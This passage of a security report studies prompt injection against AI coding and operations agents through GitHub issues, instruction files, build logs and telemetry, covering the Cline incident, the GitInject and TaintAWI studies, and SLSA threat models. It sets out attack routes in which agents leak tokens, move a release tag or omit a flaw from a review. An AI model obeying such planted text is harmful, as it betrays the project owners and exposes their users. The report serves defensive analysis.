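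Those tokens could also publish production releases. Two of the three services that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, not to a single product. On the third, npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied to Cline's own release process, so someone with a nightly token could publish directly to npm without approval.

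Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, and the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, executed the test code on every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The later steps relied on a cache-tampering method that Khan had already used in reports to other projects.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 28 January | Another account opens an issue containing Khan's test text |
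| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing token |
| 17 February | Someone uses one of the tokens to publish Cline CLI 2.3.0 |

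Khan followed up three times in January and February before going public, and received only a ticket number that appeared to be automated. Cline later called its response time unacceptable.

Most retellings overstate how certain it is that the intruder came in through the agent. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, an investigation carried out largely by an AI tool, is the source for the issue of 28 January and treats it as the confirmed point of entry. Khan, however, calls the entry point unclear and the triage agent "the most obvious path". Cline's explanation of the flaw describes what an attacker could do with it. The dates fit well, and nobody has proposed a better explanation, but the link from that issue to the stolen token is circumstantial.

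The rest of the account is more certain because Cline has admitted it. On 9 February its staff deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's management page for the organization, which listed no active tokens, but the exposed one didn't appear in that view. Khan passed on the anonymous warning the next day. Cline answered that it had finished replacing its credentials and had found no unauthorized release. An unauthorized release followed six days later.

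GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) puts the unauthorized release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It matched the previous version except for one added step, which installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the package in those eight hours. The number of people affected is unknown but probably smaller, since build machines and security scanners also download packages. Cline's editor extensions, which had passed five million installations, were not part of the incident.

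The advisory rates the severity as low, and Cline calls the added software benign. Likhith, who works for StepSecurity, disagrees, because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to files, credentials and a terminal. The low rating fits what the intruder chose to do, but it understates how serious the flaw was, because the same token could have published anything under Cline's name.

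Cline removed its issue and pull request bots, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and moved npm publishing to a method that ties each release to a GitHub Actions run. The advisory presents the publishing change as part of the repair, but Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used the same method. If Likhith is right, Cline had adopted the safer method but left an old token working. npm accepted version 2.3.0 even though it was not published this way, and Likhith writes that this difference helped StepSecurity flag the release within 14 minutes.

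### GitInject: attacks on real workflows

Khan could test only part of the attack route without attacking Cline. GitInject, first published in June 2026 and revised since, avoids this problem by running each attack against a temporary GitHub repository. Its software creates the repository, installs a working agent workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would, and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks the result, mostly by inspecting the repository, and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues owned every repository they attacked and paid for the tests themselves.

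The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, of which 15 worked with at least one model. Each of the four agents was vulnerable to at least one attack they rated highly severe. One issue got Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories, although the agent was running GPT-4o mini, a small and old model.

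Where the planted text arrived mattered a great deal. Coding agents look for an instruction file in the project they are working on, where the owners explain their conventions. When a pipeline loads a proposed change for review, it can also load the proposer's version of that file. The agent then treats an outsider's text as instructions from the project's owners. The customer's name in the theatre's error message also became more credible along the way, but text in an instruction file gains the authority to direct the agent.

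| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
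| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table omits an attack that uses a very long pull request to run up the owner's bill. It worked against all four agents and cost the owner about $1.11 per request with Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of the attacks targeted credentials. Others, more like the planted diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom study, tried to distort the agent's judgment. In one, a pull request added a deliberately flawed security module and an instruction file that excluded that type of flaw from the review. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, though Claude caught it when the file was absent. The agent ran no forbidden commands and leaked no secrets, so a monitor watching its actions would have found nothing to flag.

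The difference in success between instruction files and pull request text doesn't seem to depend on the attack's exact wording. The researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each and ran every version against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked when placed in an instruction file and failed when placed in pull request text. The instruction-file attacks also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. But on Hugging Face, an attempt to steal a token through pull request text also worked in all five runs, so a model that resists such attacks on GitHub won't necessarily resist them elsewhere.

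Five identical runs are a small sample. The researchers calculate that zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The Gemini workflow also used a riskier trigger than Google's example does, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the project's secrets from an outsider's change. Google documents that option with a security warning. The results reflect the systems at the time of testing. The researchers told the companies about the flaws before publishing, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in the table.

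GitInject also tested defences, using nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on the build machine's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
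| The three measures above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All of the above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow file and had no drawbacks in these tests, so there seems to be little reason for any project not to do it. The filter on authors achieves its apparently perfect result by refusing to review strangers' changes, which is the agent's main job on many public projects. It also depends on trusted accounts not being hijacked. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported in November 2026 that attackers had used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories.

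An agent that can't merge code can't let a malicious change into the project on its own, which is a real gain. The attacks in the last row still count as successful because they produce a misleading review or leak a credential, and a maintainer may act on the review.

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run for an outside contributor. The researchers left this out of the comparison because the service would then wait for a person instead of running automatically. Refusing a run blocks any attack in it, but once the maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as before.

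### Why simulators gave the wrong answer

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, which return a made-up result when the agent asks to run a command. Isbarov and colleagues tested how well simulators predict what happens on a real build machine by adapting a set of pipeline attacks for three well-known ones, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They compared simulated and real results on 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task for the agent. In the real runs, 14 of the 69 worked.

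| Simulator | Real attacks it predicted, of 14 | False alarms, of 55 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 attacks that succeeded in reality, or 71.4%. The two simulators with better overall agreement missed all 14. Their agreement was high because the other 55 of the 69 attacks failed in reality, so even a test that always predicted failure would score well.

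The misses occurred because the simulator never ran GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code, which had left a working token on the real machine. When a model followed the planted instruction and looked for the token in the simulator, it found nothing, and the simulator recorded a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because the simulator allowed actions that failed on the real machine, where, for example, network rules stopped the agent from sending data to an outside server.

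I would not read 71.4% as a general error rate for AgentDojo, and neither do its critics.

Six of the ten attacks depend on things that exist only on a live build machine, so the researchers' choice of attacks largely determined the result. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three simulators was designed for build pipelines, and one that modelled the machine's files and network would do better. The comparison is still relevant to LogJack, which recorded what a model tried to do but not what a real machine would have allowed.

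### Following a stranger's text through 13,392 workflows

GitInject covers a handful of workflows in depth. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues scanned thousands without running any of them. They use "agentic workflow injection" to mean a flaw that lets an outsider's text reach an AI model in a workflow and influence what the workflow then does.

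Malicious text in a build pipeline can cause damage in two ways. In the pattern called prompt-to-agent, the text reaches an agent, which does the damage with its own tools. Cline's triage workflow had this flaw. In prompt-to-script, the model only writes an answer, and an ordinary script later acts on it.

Suppose the theatre publishes its booking program as an open-source project. A model reads each new issue and replies with a label such as "refunds" or "printing", which a script then attaches. Although the model has no tools, a stranger's issue can influence its reply, and the script uses that reply with the workflow's permissions. If the script accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst outcome is a wrong label. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what else the script does with the text.

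The research tool TaintAWI marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and follows it through the workflow file. When marked text enters a model's prompt, the tool marks the model's answer as well. It reports a flaw if marked text reaches an agent with tools or a script that can change something, unless a working check keeps outsiders from triggering that part of the workflow. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions doesn't count as a check.

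The tool reported 519 flaws in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7 for every 100 workflows scanned.

| Among the 496 confirmed cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Text came from an issue's title or description | 429 |
| Text came from a pull request's title or description | 50 |
| Prompt-to-script | 419 |
| Prompt-to-agent | 103 |
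| Both patterns | 26 |
| Could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment | 391 |
| Could lead to shell commands or other tool use | 307 |

"Exploitable" here is a judgment from reading the workflow. GitInject shows why such judgments need care, since GitHub's own rules can stop an attack that appears workable when read. Wang and colleagues accept that their method can overstate what is feasible, but the maintainers' responses are some reassurance. The researchers formally reported 85 cases, heard back about 26, and had 24 accepted or fixed. One acknowledged case was in OpenAI's Codex repository.

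The count could also be too low. Four other scanners made thousands of reports that TaintAWI did not, and the researchers found 13 real flaws in a sample of 400 of them. Those scanners found at most 78 of the 496, mainly because they stop following the text once it reaches a model.

Many projects were exposed unnecessarily. An outsider's text could reach a model or a later script in 881 workflows, and 362 of them had an effective check on who could start the process. Most of these relied on a check built into the action they used, but only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions that the researchers examined offered one.

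Wang and colleagues advise developers to check who is asking, limit permissions and validate the model's answer before a script uses it. They also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text itself. The last suggestion seems weak because, although it keeps the stranger's text out of the developer's instructions, the agent still reads it as a tool result, and Tenet's agents acted on text that reached them the same way.

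### A campaign that needed no AI

On 1 September 2026 an attacker tried a similar approach against conventional automation. Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware reported the campaign on 29 October. The attacker posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories and hid commands in parts of the posts that GitHub doesn't display. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026), 67 of the posts appeared within 43 minutes.

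The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code, according to Owen's *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (2026). The campaign targeted 61 repositories, but Radware found evidence that the commands ran in only two cases and couldn't tell whether any code had changed.

Pasting issue titles into shell code is an old mistake with a known fix, much like the one behind CVE-2020-15228. If a workflow passes untrusted text to a script as a value, the shell will never treat it as code. Nothing similar guarantees that an agent will not treat the text as instructions. However, the September attacker did not need to know about models or depend on how one responded, so removing a project's AI agent without fixing the shell code leaves the project vulnerable.

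### The thinner evidence on CI output

Almost everything above concerns text that people type into GitHub, and there is much less evidence on build and test output. LogJack included six planted items that imitated CI output but gave no separate result for them. Wang and colleagues mention logs among the things an agent may read, but their tool tracks only issues, pull requests, comments, reviews, discussions, and branch and commit details. Their 496 cases therefore don't show how many workflows pass a stranger's test output to an agent.

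The best direct evidence is an experiment that GitInject excludes from its main results. It used a workflow that gives Claude the log of a failed build and asks it to fix the fault. A pull request added a test whose failure message contained planted instructions. When the pull request came from the repository owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs. Claude wrote the missing code, then moved an existing release tag to the new, unreviewed version. Anyone who relied on that tag would have received the altered code, as users of tj-actions did in 2025.

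A repeat attempt from an outsider's account failed to start the agent, because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty when a change comes from a fork. An attacker would need write access to the repository to get past this check, and anyone with write access already has easier ways to do harm.

This result can't be credited to the model or the log, because Claude obeyed the planted text every time it saw it and nothing inspected the log before it reached the agent. But the test also favored the attacker, because the workflow's instructions told Claude to carry out any deployment steps mentioned in the error log. An agent told only to find the fault might have behaved differently, but Isbarov and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

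Neither study tested the other outside source of build output, the warnings that a dependency prints as it installs. These warnings appear in builds that the project's own staff start, with whatever permissions those builds have, so filtering pull requests by author wouldn't stop them.

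## What the cases change in supply chain threat models

A software supply chain is everything that goes into making a program and delivering it to its users. A threat model of the chain lists the places where an attacker could interfere. Such models mostly cover tampering with the source code, the build, a dependency or the finished package. In most of the cases described so far, the attacker got text into a log or telemetry record without altering any of these, and an agent with access to servers, credentials or code acted on the text.

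### Where telemetry falls on the SLSA map

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software against tampering. Version 1.2 includes a map of the threats to software between producer and user.

| Part of the map | What the attacker does | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | Makes harmful software on purpose | SpySheriff, a fake anti-spyware program |
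| B. Authoring and reviewing | Gets a bad change in through the normal process | A SushiSwap contractor who redirected cryptocurrency |
| C. Source code management | Breaks into the system that stores the code | Two malicious changes on PHP's server |
| D. External build parameters | Builds from the wrong source or settings | The Great Suspender |
| E. Build process | Interferes while the build runs | SolarWinds |
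| F. Artifact publication | Uploads a package that the official process didn't make | Codecov |
| G. Distribution channel | Swaps the package on its way to users | Package mirrors, shown by a researcher |
| H. Package selection | Gets the user to fetch the wrong package | A lookalike of Browserify |
| I. Usage | Exploits unsafe use of the software | Default passwords |

The SLSA threat model applies to each dependency in turn, and several earlier attacks fit it well. The tj-actions attackers moved version tags, which SLSA lists under B. The intruder at Cline probably tampered with a build cache (E) and then uploaded a package with a stolen token (F).

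SLSA's threat map doesn't include telemetry. Its list of threats mentions logging only as a safeguard, because audit logs help to catch administrators who abuse their powers. The nearest entry, under B, warns that an attacker may influence a robot account that can review or contribute code, and recommends more human review. A coding agent is such a robot, so the map covers an agent that submits a bad change. But the entry doesn't specify how the attacker influences the robot, and it doesn't cover harm that the robot does before it submits anything.

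Supply chain threat models leave out telemetry because they trace software from author to user, while telemetry travels back from running software to the people who maintain it. When only engineers read telemetry, a false entry could affect the next release only by persuading one of them. A coding agent that reads telemetry can also run commands and edit code, so a false entry could affect the release without persuading an engineer.

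SLSA leaves out telemetry, which is reasonable given its purpose of showing that a piece of software is what it appears to be. In a keynote at the NDSS security conference, Enck (2026) used a broader definition of the supply chain that includes operational infrastructure and developers' tools. That definition would cover a monitoring service that sends data to a coding agent, since the service is both.

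Work on extending the map has so far focused on other gaps. SLSA's *current activities* describes draft requirements for detecting tampering with build machines, and another draft on dependencies. *Proposal*, by the GitHub user razashariff, suggests SLSA levels for AI agents that would cover an agent's code, model, settings and MCP servers, with signatures or hashes to reveal changes. This would help against a counterfeit tool, but Sentry's MCP server was genuine in Tenet's tests, so it would have passed such a check and still delivered the forged report.

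### The cases side by side

| Case | Access the writer needed | Channel | Reader | Resulting action | Measured rate | Real harm documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsDoom | Any visitor | Logs and traces | AIOps agents | Proposed a harmful remedy | 162 of 180 | No, test systems |
| LogJack | Any user, by assumption | Cloud logs, error reports, build output | Eight models | Tried to run the planted command | 0% to 86.2% | No, commands intercepted |
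| Agentjacking | A public Sentry key | Error report | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | Ran Tenet's test package | 85%, number of attempts unclear | No criminal use, but test code ran at outside organizations |
| Ghostjacking, Cloudflare | Any visitor | Firewall log | Claude Code, Cursor | Changed DNS records | 90% with Claude Code | No, laboratory test |
| Ghostjacking, Datadog | A public Datadog key | Alert | Claude Code | Ran a command and exposed credentials | None published | No, laboratory test |
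| Ghostjacking, Sentry | A public Sentry key | Error report, then Seer's analysis | Seer, then Cursor | Ran code | None published | No, laboratory test |
| GitInject, build log | Write access to the repository | Test failure message | Claude | Moved a release tag | 5 of 5 | No, researchers' own repository |
| Cline | A free GitHub account | Issue title | Claude | Probably exposed a publishing token | None | Yes, an unauthorized release |

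The rates can't be ranked because each counts something different, but the last column is easier to compare. Cline is the only case with documented harm from a real intruder, and its channel was an issue title, which is not strictly telemetry. The argument for adding telemetry to threat models therefore rests on demonstrations, though Tenet reached agents that other organizations were using for real work.

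### Influence without the right to change code

Anyone can suggest a change to a public project, but somebody with the right to commit code has to accept it. The attacks in the table appear to weaken that protection, since the second column shows that only the one through the build log needed write access. Shah's tests assume that an attacker could plant the items with so little access, because Shah put them in place directly. Pasquini and colleagues, however, delivered theirs from outside.

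However, none of these cases shows planted telemetry leading an agent to write malicious code that reached a product's users. The outsiders mostly influenced things outside the code, such as server settings, DNS records and developers' machines, which code review does not protect.

Such access can still be enough to reach users, because an intruder who holds a publishing token, as Cline's did, doesn't need to get a change accepted into the repository. A threat model for the theatre's booking program would therefore have to include everyone who can write text that its agent reads, including every customer who fills in the booking form. The theatre can't vet its customers as it vets its programmers.

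### Harm at the moment of reading

Many supply chain controls apply when somebody accepts a piece of software. In SLSA's examples, a user's tools reject a package because it came from the wrong source or build system. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent changed the DNS records with a tool it already had, so there was no package to reject.

The Sentry and Datadog demonstrations involved a package, so a check at installation might have helped. But an attacker can openly build a harmful package from their own source code, and its record of origin will be accurate. SLSA doesn't directly address malicious producers and leaves users to decide whom to trust. In both demonstrations, the user's agent made that decision after reading a false report.

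An agent that reads outside data can do direct harm only if it can also act. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's view that the Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog attacks have "the same shape", in which an AI trusts outside data and can also act on it. Tenet expects the same problem in other pairings, such as the log search product Splunk with a build system, or Datadog with Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. This prediction is based on the design rather than on tests, but it identifies the combination that a threat model should look for.

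A software inventory wouldn't reveal these pairings. Even an accurate list of every component in the theatre's booking program wouldn't show that an agent reads customers' names from the error log.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has a permission and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the classic example, a compiler could write to a computer centre's billing file, but its users could not. Users could choose where the compiler saved its output, so a user who named the billing file got the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

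The agent in the Cloudflare demonstration is in the same position as the compiler. It can edit a company's DNS records, and it reads text written by strangers who can't.

The compiler is easier to fix because it can check whether the user who named the file has permission to write there. If an agent's software makes the same check, it will look up the developer who assigned the task, and that developer is allowed to change DNS records or install packages. The software has no request from the stranger to refuse, because the stranger's text only changed how the agent carried out the developer's request.

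The confused deputy idea fits some cases less well. Many agents in the role tested in the AIOpsDoom trials would only recommend a remedy. An engineer would then apply it with their own permissions, so the engineer would be the confused deputy. At Cline, the weak point was a shared cache rather than the triage agent's own permissions. SLSA briefly mentions confused deputies as one reason a company shouldn't infer from its access settings that every release went through the official process. Cline's settings for the triage job similarly looked safe, despite the weakness in the shared cache.

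### Genuine packages as the attacker's choice

One of the harmful remedies in the AIOpsDoom trials was downgrading a program to an older version with known security flaws. In *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, Schneier gives such a downgrade as an example of the harm false telemetry can cause.

An old release is difficult for supply chain controls to handle because it is genuine. Its maintainers wrote it, the official system built it, and any valid signature on it stays valid. The closest category in SLSA's threat model is package selection, which covers lookalike names and public packages that take the name of a company's internal one. In both situations, the user receives something they didn't mean to request, whereas an agent that has accepted a false diagnosis receives exactly the version it requested.

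To catch this, a company would have to check whether the version is safe to use, not just where it came from. For old releases, it can use lists of known flaws. Those lists are less useful against the study's other package attack, which added a new software source, because the attacker could put a package there that nobody had examined.

### From one developer to many users

A developer's machine may hold credentials for publishing software that many others install. Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025) lists a case from August 2025, in which attackers used a compromised token to publish malicious versions of Nx, a build tool. Scripts in these versions used AI command-line tools already installed on developers' machines, including Claude and Gemini, to look for things to steal. The attackers stole cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and login keys from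 thousands of developers.

The following month, self-spreading malware reached a package called ctrl/tinycolor. It collected npm credentials and used them to publish more malicious packages. It compromised more than 40 packages, which together had over two million downloads a week. That figure reflects the packages' usual downloads, not the number of victims.

Trail of Bits doesn't attribute either attack to planted telemetry, so the spread from one developer to many users is an older problem. Telemetry adds another possible way to reach the first developer. The attacker's reach then depends on the credentials they find. A token for a popular package can expose everyone who installs the next release, but if the machine has no publishing rights, the attacker can only get to what its owner has access to.

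### False data without an instruction

Most of the planted texts in these cases contained instructions or recommendations for the agent, but an attacker might not need either. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses Python libraries by how often they have worked before. The attacker falsely reports failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one. The malicious library then has a better record, so the agent recommends it to later users.

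Suppose a legitimate library has worked in 950 of 1,000 recorded runs, a success rate of 95%. If an attacker adds 1,000 false records of failed runs, the rate falls to 47.5%. A malicious library with 300 false records of successful runs and no other history has a rate of 100%. An agent that prefers the malicious library because of these rates is reasoning correctly, but the records it relies on are false.

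This is a thought experiment, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often it would work. It also assumes access that the writers in the table didn't have, since ordinary visitors can rarely add to a company's success statistics. That access would be easier to get if the statistics came from copies of the agent on users' own machines, because a user could then report made-up results.

These records contain no instructions, so detecting planted instructions or training a model to ignore orders in tool output wouldn't help. Replacing what the outsider supplies with neutral labels, as AIOpsShield does, wouldn't help either, because here the outsider supplies the success or failure itself, and the agent has no statistics without it.

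Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a single source that supplies an outsized share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures. They also suggest comparing what the client programs sent with what the analytics system received. This would reveal results changed in transit, but not false results sent by a client.

### Two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6

A threat model normally includes an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. The published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much that estimate depends on the test.

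| | LogJack | Tenet's Cloudflare test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Investigate and fix cloud faults | Review blocked web requests |
| Tools | Five test tools that never ran a command | Claude Code connected to Cloudflare |
| Attack | 32 fixed items, the same for every model | One attack aimed at this setup |
| What counted as success | The first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly | The agent changed the DNS records |
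| Result | 0 of 160 | 9 times out of 10 |

The same behaviour could have scored differently on the two measures. Shah's program recognized dangerous commands by type, including changing permissions, accessing credentials and deleting data. The listed types did not include DNS changes, so LogJack might not have counted the action that Tenet measured.

In 31 trials, LogJack also stopped the conversation after Sonnet ran a dangerous command of its own, so it is unknown whether Sonnet would have then run the planted one. The zero result therefore shows only that Sonnet never ran the planted command first, and does not establish complete resistance.

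Both figures can be correct for what they measured, but they aren't fixed properties of the model, so a company can't assume that either applies to its own agent, which will have different tools and tasks.

### What a low rate means over many readings

An agent may read planted text many times, and an attacker can plant more than one piece. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of LogJack trials. If ten readings were independent, the chance of the model running a planted command at least once would be 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or about 60%. The uncertainty in the 8.8% rate, from 4.9% to 14.2%, puts that chance between 39% and 78%.

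But the readings are probably not independent. The 8.8% is an average over 32 items and represents 14 successes. All 14 could have come from three items, two that worked in all five of their trials and one that worked in four. In that case, an attacker who planted one item at random would succeed about 9% of the time (3 in 32), and further readings of the same item would hardly change that. Shah doesn't publish Opus's results for each item, but GPT-4o showed this all-or-nothing pattern on at least two items.

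Ten different texts would give the attacker a better chance than ten readings of the same text. An attacker who could find out which text works might do better than 60% with a single reading. The simple calculation is a useful warning that 8.8% isn't negligible, but it doesn't predict what a particular company would experience.

### Whether this is a new kind of attack

These cases can reasonably be seen as ordinary prompt injection in a new place. Infosecurity Magazine likens Agentjacking to indirect prompt injection, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) groups AIOpsDoom with other ways of manipulating an agent's goals and plans. Similarly, in *Defensive Research, Weaponized* (2025), Proulx, who leads research at the security company BoostSecurity, found no new class of vulnerability in that year's supply chain attacks, only familiar faults in build systems and stolen maintainer accounts.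 That review came before LogJack and Tenet's tests, but the faults behind the Cline incident would fit its findings well.

The argument is largely right about the mechanism, since in each case a model gives text from an untrusted source more weight than it deserves. But a threat model mainly lists the places where an attacker can get in, so an old attack in a new place is a reason to revise it.

Where the planted text appears also affects which defences work. In Shah's tests, commercial filters missed almost all the planted items in logs but recognized the same items when they stood alone. The failure of stock injection phrases in the AIOpsDoom study suggests that location affects which attacks work too. A company that had tested its agent only with hostile web pages would have learned little about either result.

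General catalogues of AI risks already cover prompt injection. Shah notes that OWASP, a security non-profit, puts it first in its 2025 list of risks to language model applications. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, also include the indirect form. These entries are too general for a company to learn from them which of its own logs a stranger can write to.

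Zhang and colleagues are more specific. Their categories, which follow a technical reference then in preparation in Singapore, place harmful output from outside services under prompt injection and telemetry tampering under data poisoning. The separation is useful because a company could train its agent to resist planted instructions and still have no protection against false statistics.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the broader assumption that an attacker can control whatever the agent observes, including repository files and tool output, so telemetry is untrusted from the start. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter the software that runs the agent. SLSA's guidelines are well suited to protecting that software from tampering.

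## Which provenance and integrity controls apply to logs and error reports

Software suppliers have good tools for proving where a program came from and that nobody has altered it. Companies can apply some of these tools to their logs, but the tools don't show whether a log entry is true. If a customer types a falsehood into a booking form and the program records it, the entry has a known source and nobody has altered it, but it can still mislead an agent. The tools are more useful for keeping out some forged error reports and for stopping an agent from installing a bad package.

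### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Developers pin a dependency by recording its exact version in a lockfile, often with its hash. If the hash is recorded, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match it. Pinning only a version label is weaker because somebody can move the label to different code, as the attackers did with tj-actions.

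A matching hash proves that a file is byte for byte the one somebody chose earlier, but not that they chose well. Harmless changes to a file also change its hash. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, warns that Go 1.27 compresses files differently from Go 1.26, so an archive of unchanged source code can get a new hash.

A signer creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person may have stolen the key.

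Sigstore is a free signing service that lets developers sign files without having to protect a private key for years. A developer or an automated build proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the real owner of the identity can spot signatures they didn't make. The signature proves that whoever controlled that identity at that moment signed the file.

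An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and in-toto is a widely used format for such statements. An in-toto attestation identifies the artifact by its hash and gives the statement's type and details. AdaCore, which sells programming tools, delivers in-toto attestations that record facts such as the build date and platform. The signature proves who made the statement, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

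Attestations can also record people's decisions. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that turns a request into a specification, writes code, runs checks and signs a record of the process, including any human approvals. If the request were based on a false error report, the record would still be accurate, because the checks would have passed and people would have approved the change.

Users can easily read too much into an attestation. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports on interviews with people who maintain, study and use open-source packages. Less experienced users often lacked the context to interpret the technical details, and they couldn't tell from a status indicator alone what it demonstrated. Even the word "provenance" needed explaining. PyPI, the main Python package registry, has since redesigned its pages. It also has to distinguish attestations about how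 a package was published from those about how it was built.

### SLSA build levels

SLSA grades how far a user can rely on a package's build record. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. SLSA's *Build* defines its four build levels as follows.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong code |
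| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build |

An L1 record is trivial to forge. At L2, a forger has to attack the build service or the project's use of it, which may still be easy. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which records how a change entered the code, including whether the required reviews took place.

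An attack on 11 May 2026 showed the difference between L2 and L3. The attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, all with valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), an outsider's pull request ran code that planted files in a cache shared with the release job. The release job loaded those files, and the attackers' code took the identity token the job used for signing. The Cline incident probably involved the same kind of shared cache.

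The TanStack attestations correctly named the repository, the workflow and the build service. Several reports described them as SLSA L3, but the SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2 and that an L3 service would have blocked the attack's route through the cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the L3 rules do forbid one build from planting files in another's cache. The project also acknowledges that L3 shows only that the service faithfully turned the source code into a package, not that the code was safe.

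### A log as a hash chain

A program can make a log tamper-evident by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash. Changing one entry then changes every hash after it.

A toy version of the hash can be worked out by hand. Each letter has a value, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. To get an entry's hash, we add up its letter values, add three times the previous entry's hash, and keep the last three digits.

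| Log entry | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| printer started | 187 | 187 | 187 |
| bad name Please Ring Twice | 206 | 3 × 187 + 206 = 767 | 767 |
| printer stopped | 195 | 3 × 767 + 195 = 2,496 | 496 |

Suppose an intruder changes "Twice" to "Once" in the second entry. The entry's letter total falls to 183 and its hash should now be 744, so the stored 767 reveals the change. If the intruder also corrects that hash, the third entry's stored hash becomes wrong, because it should now be 427. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because "printer stopped" would then need the hash 756.

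An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the theatre needs to keep a copy of the latest hash, 496, somewhere the intruder can't reach. The theatre can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, since the shortened chain would still be valid on its own.

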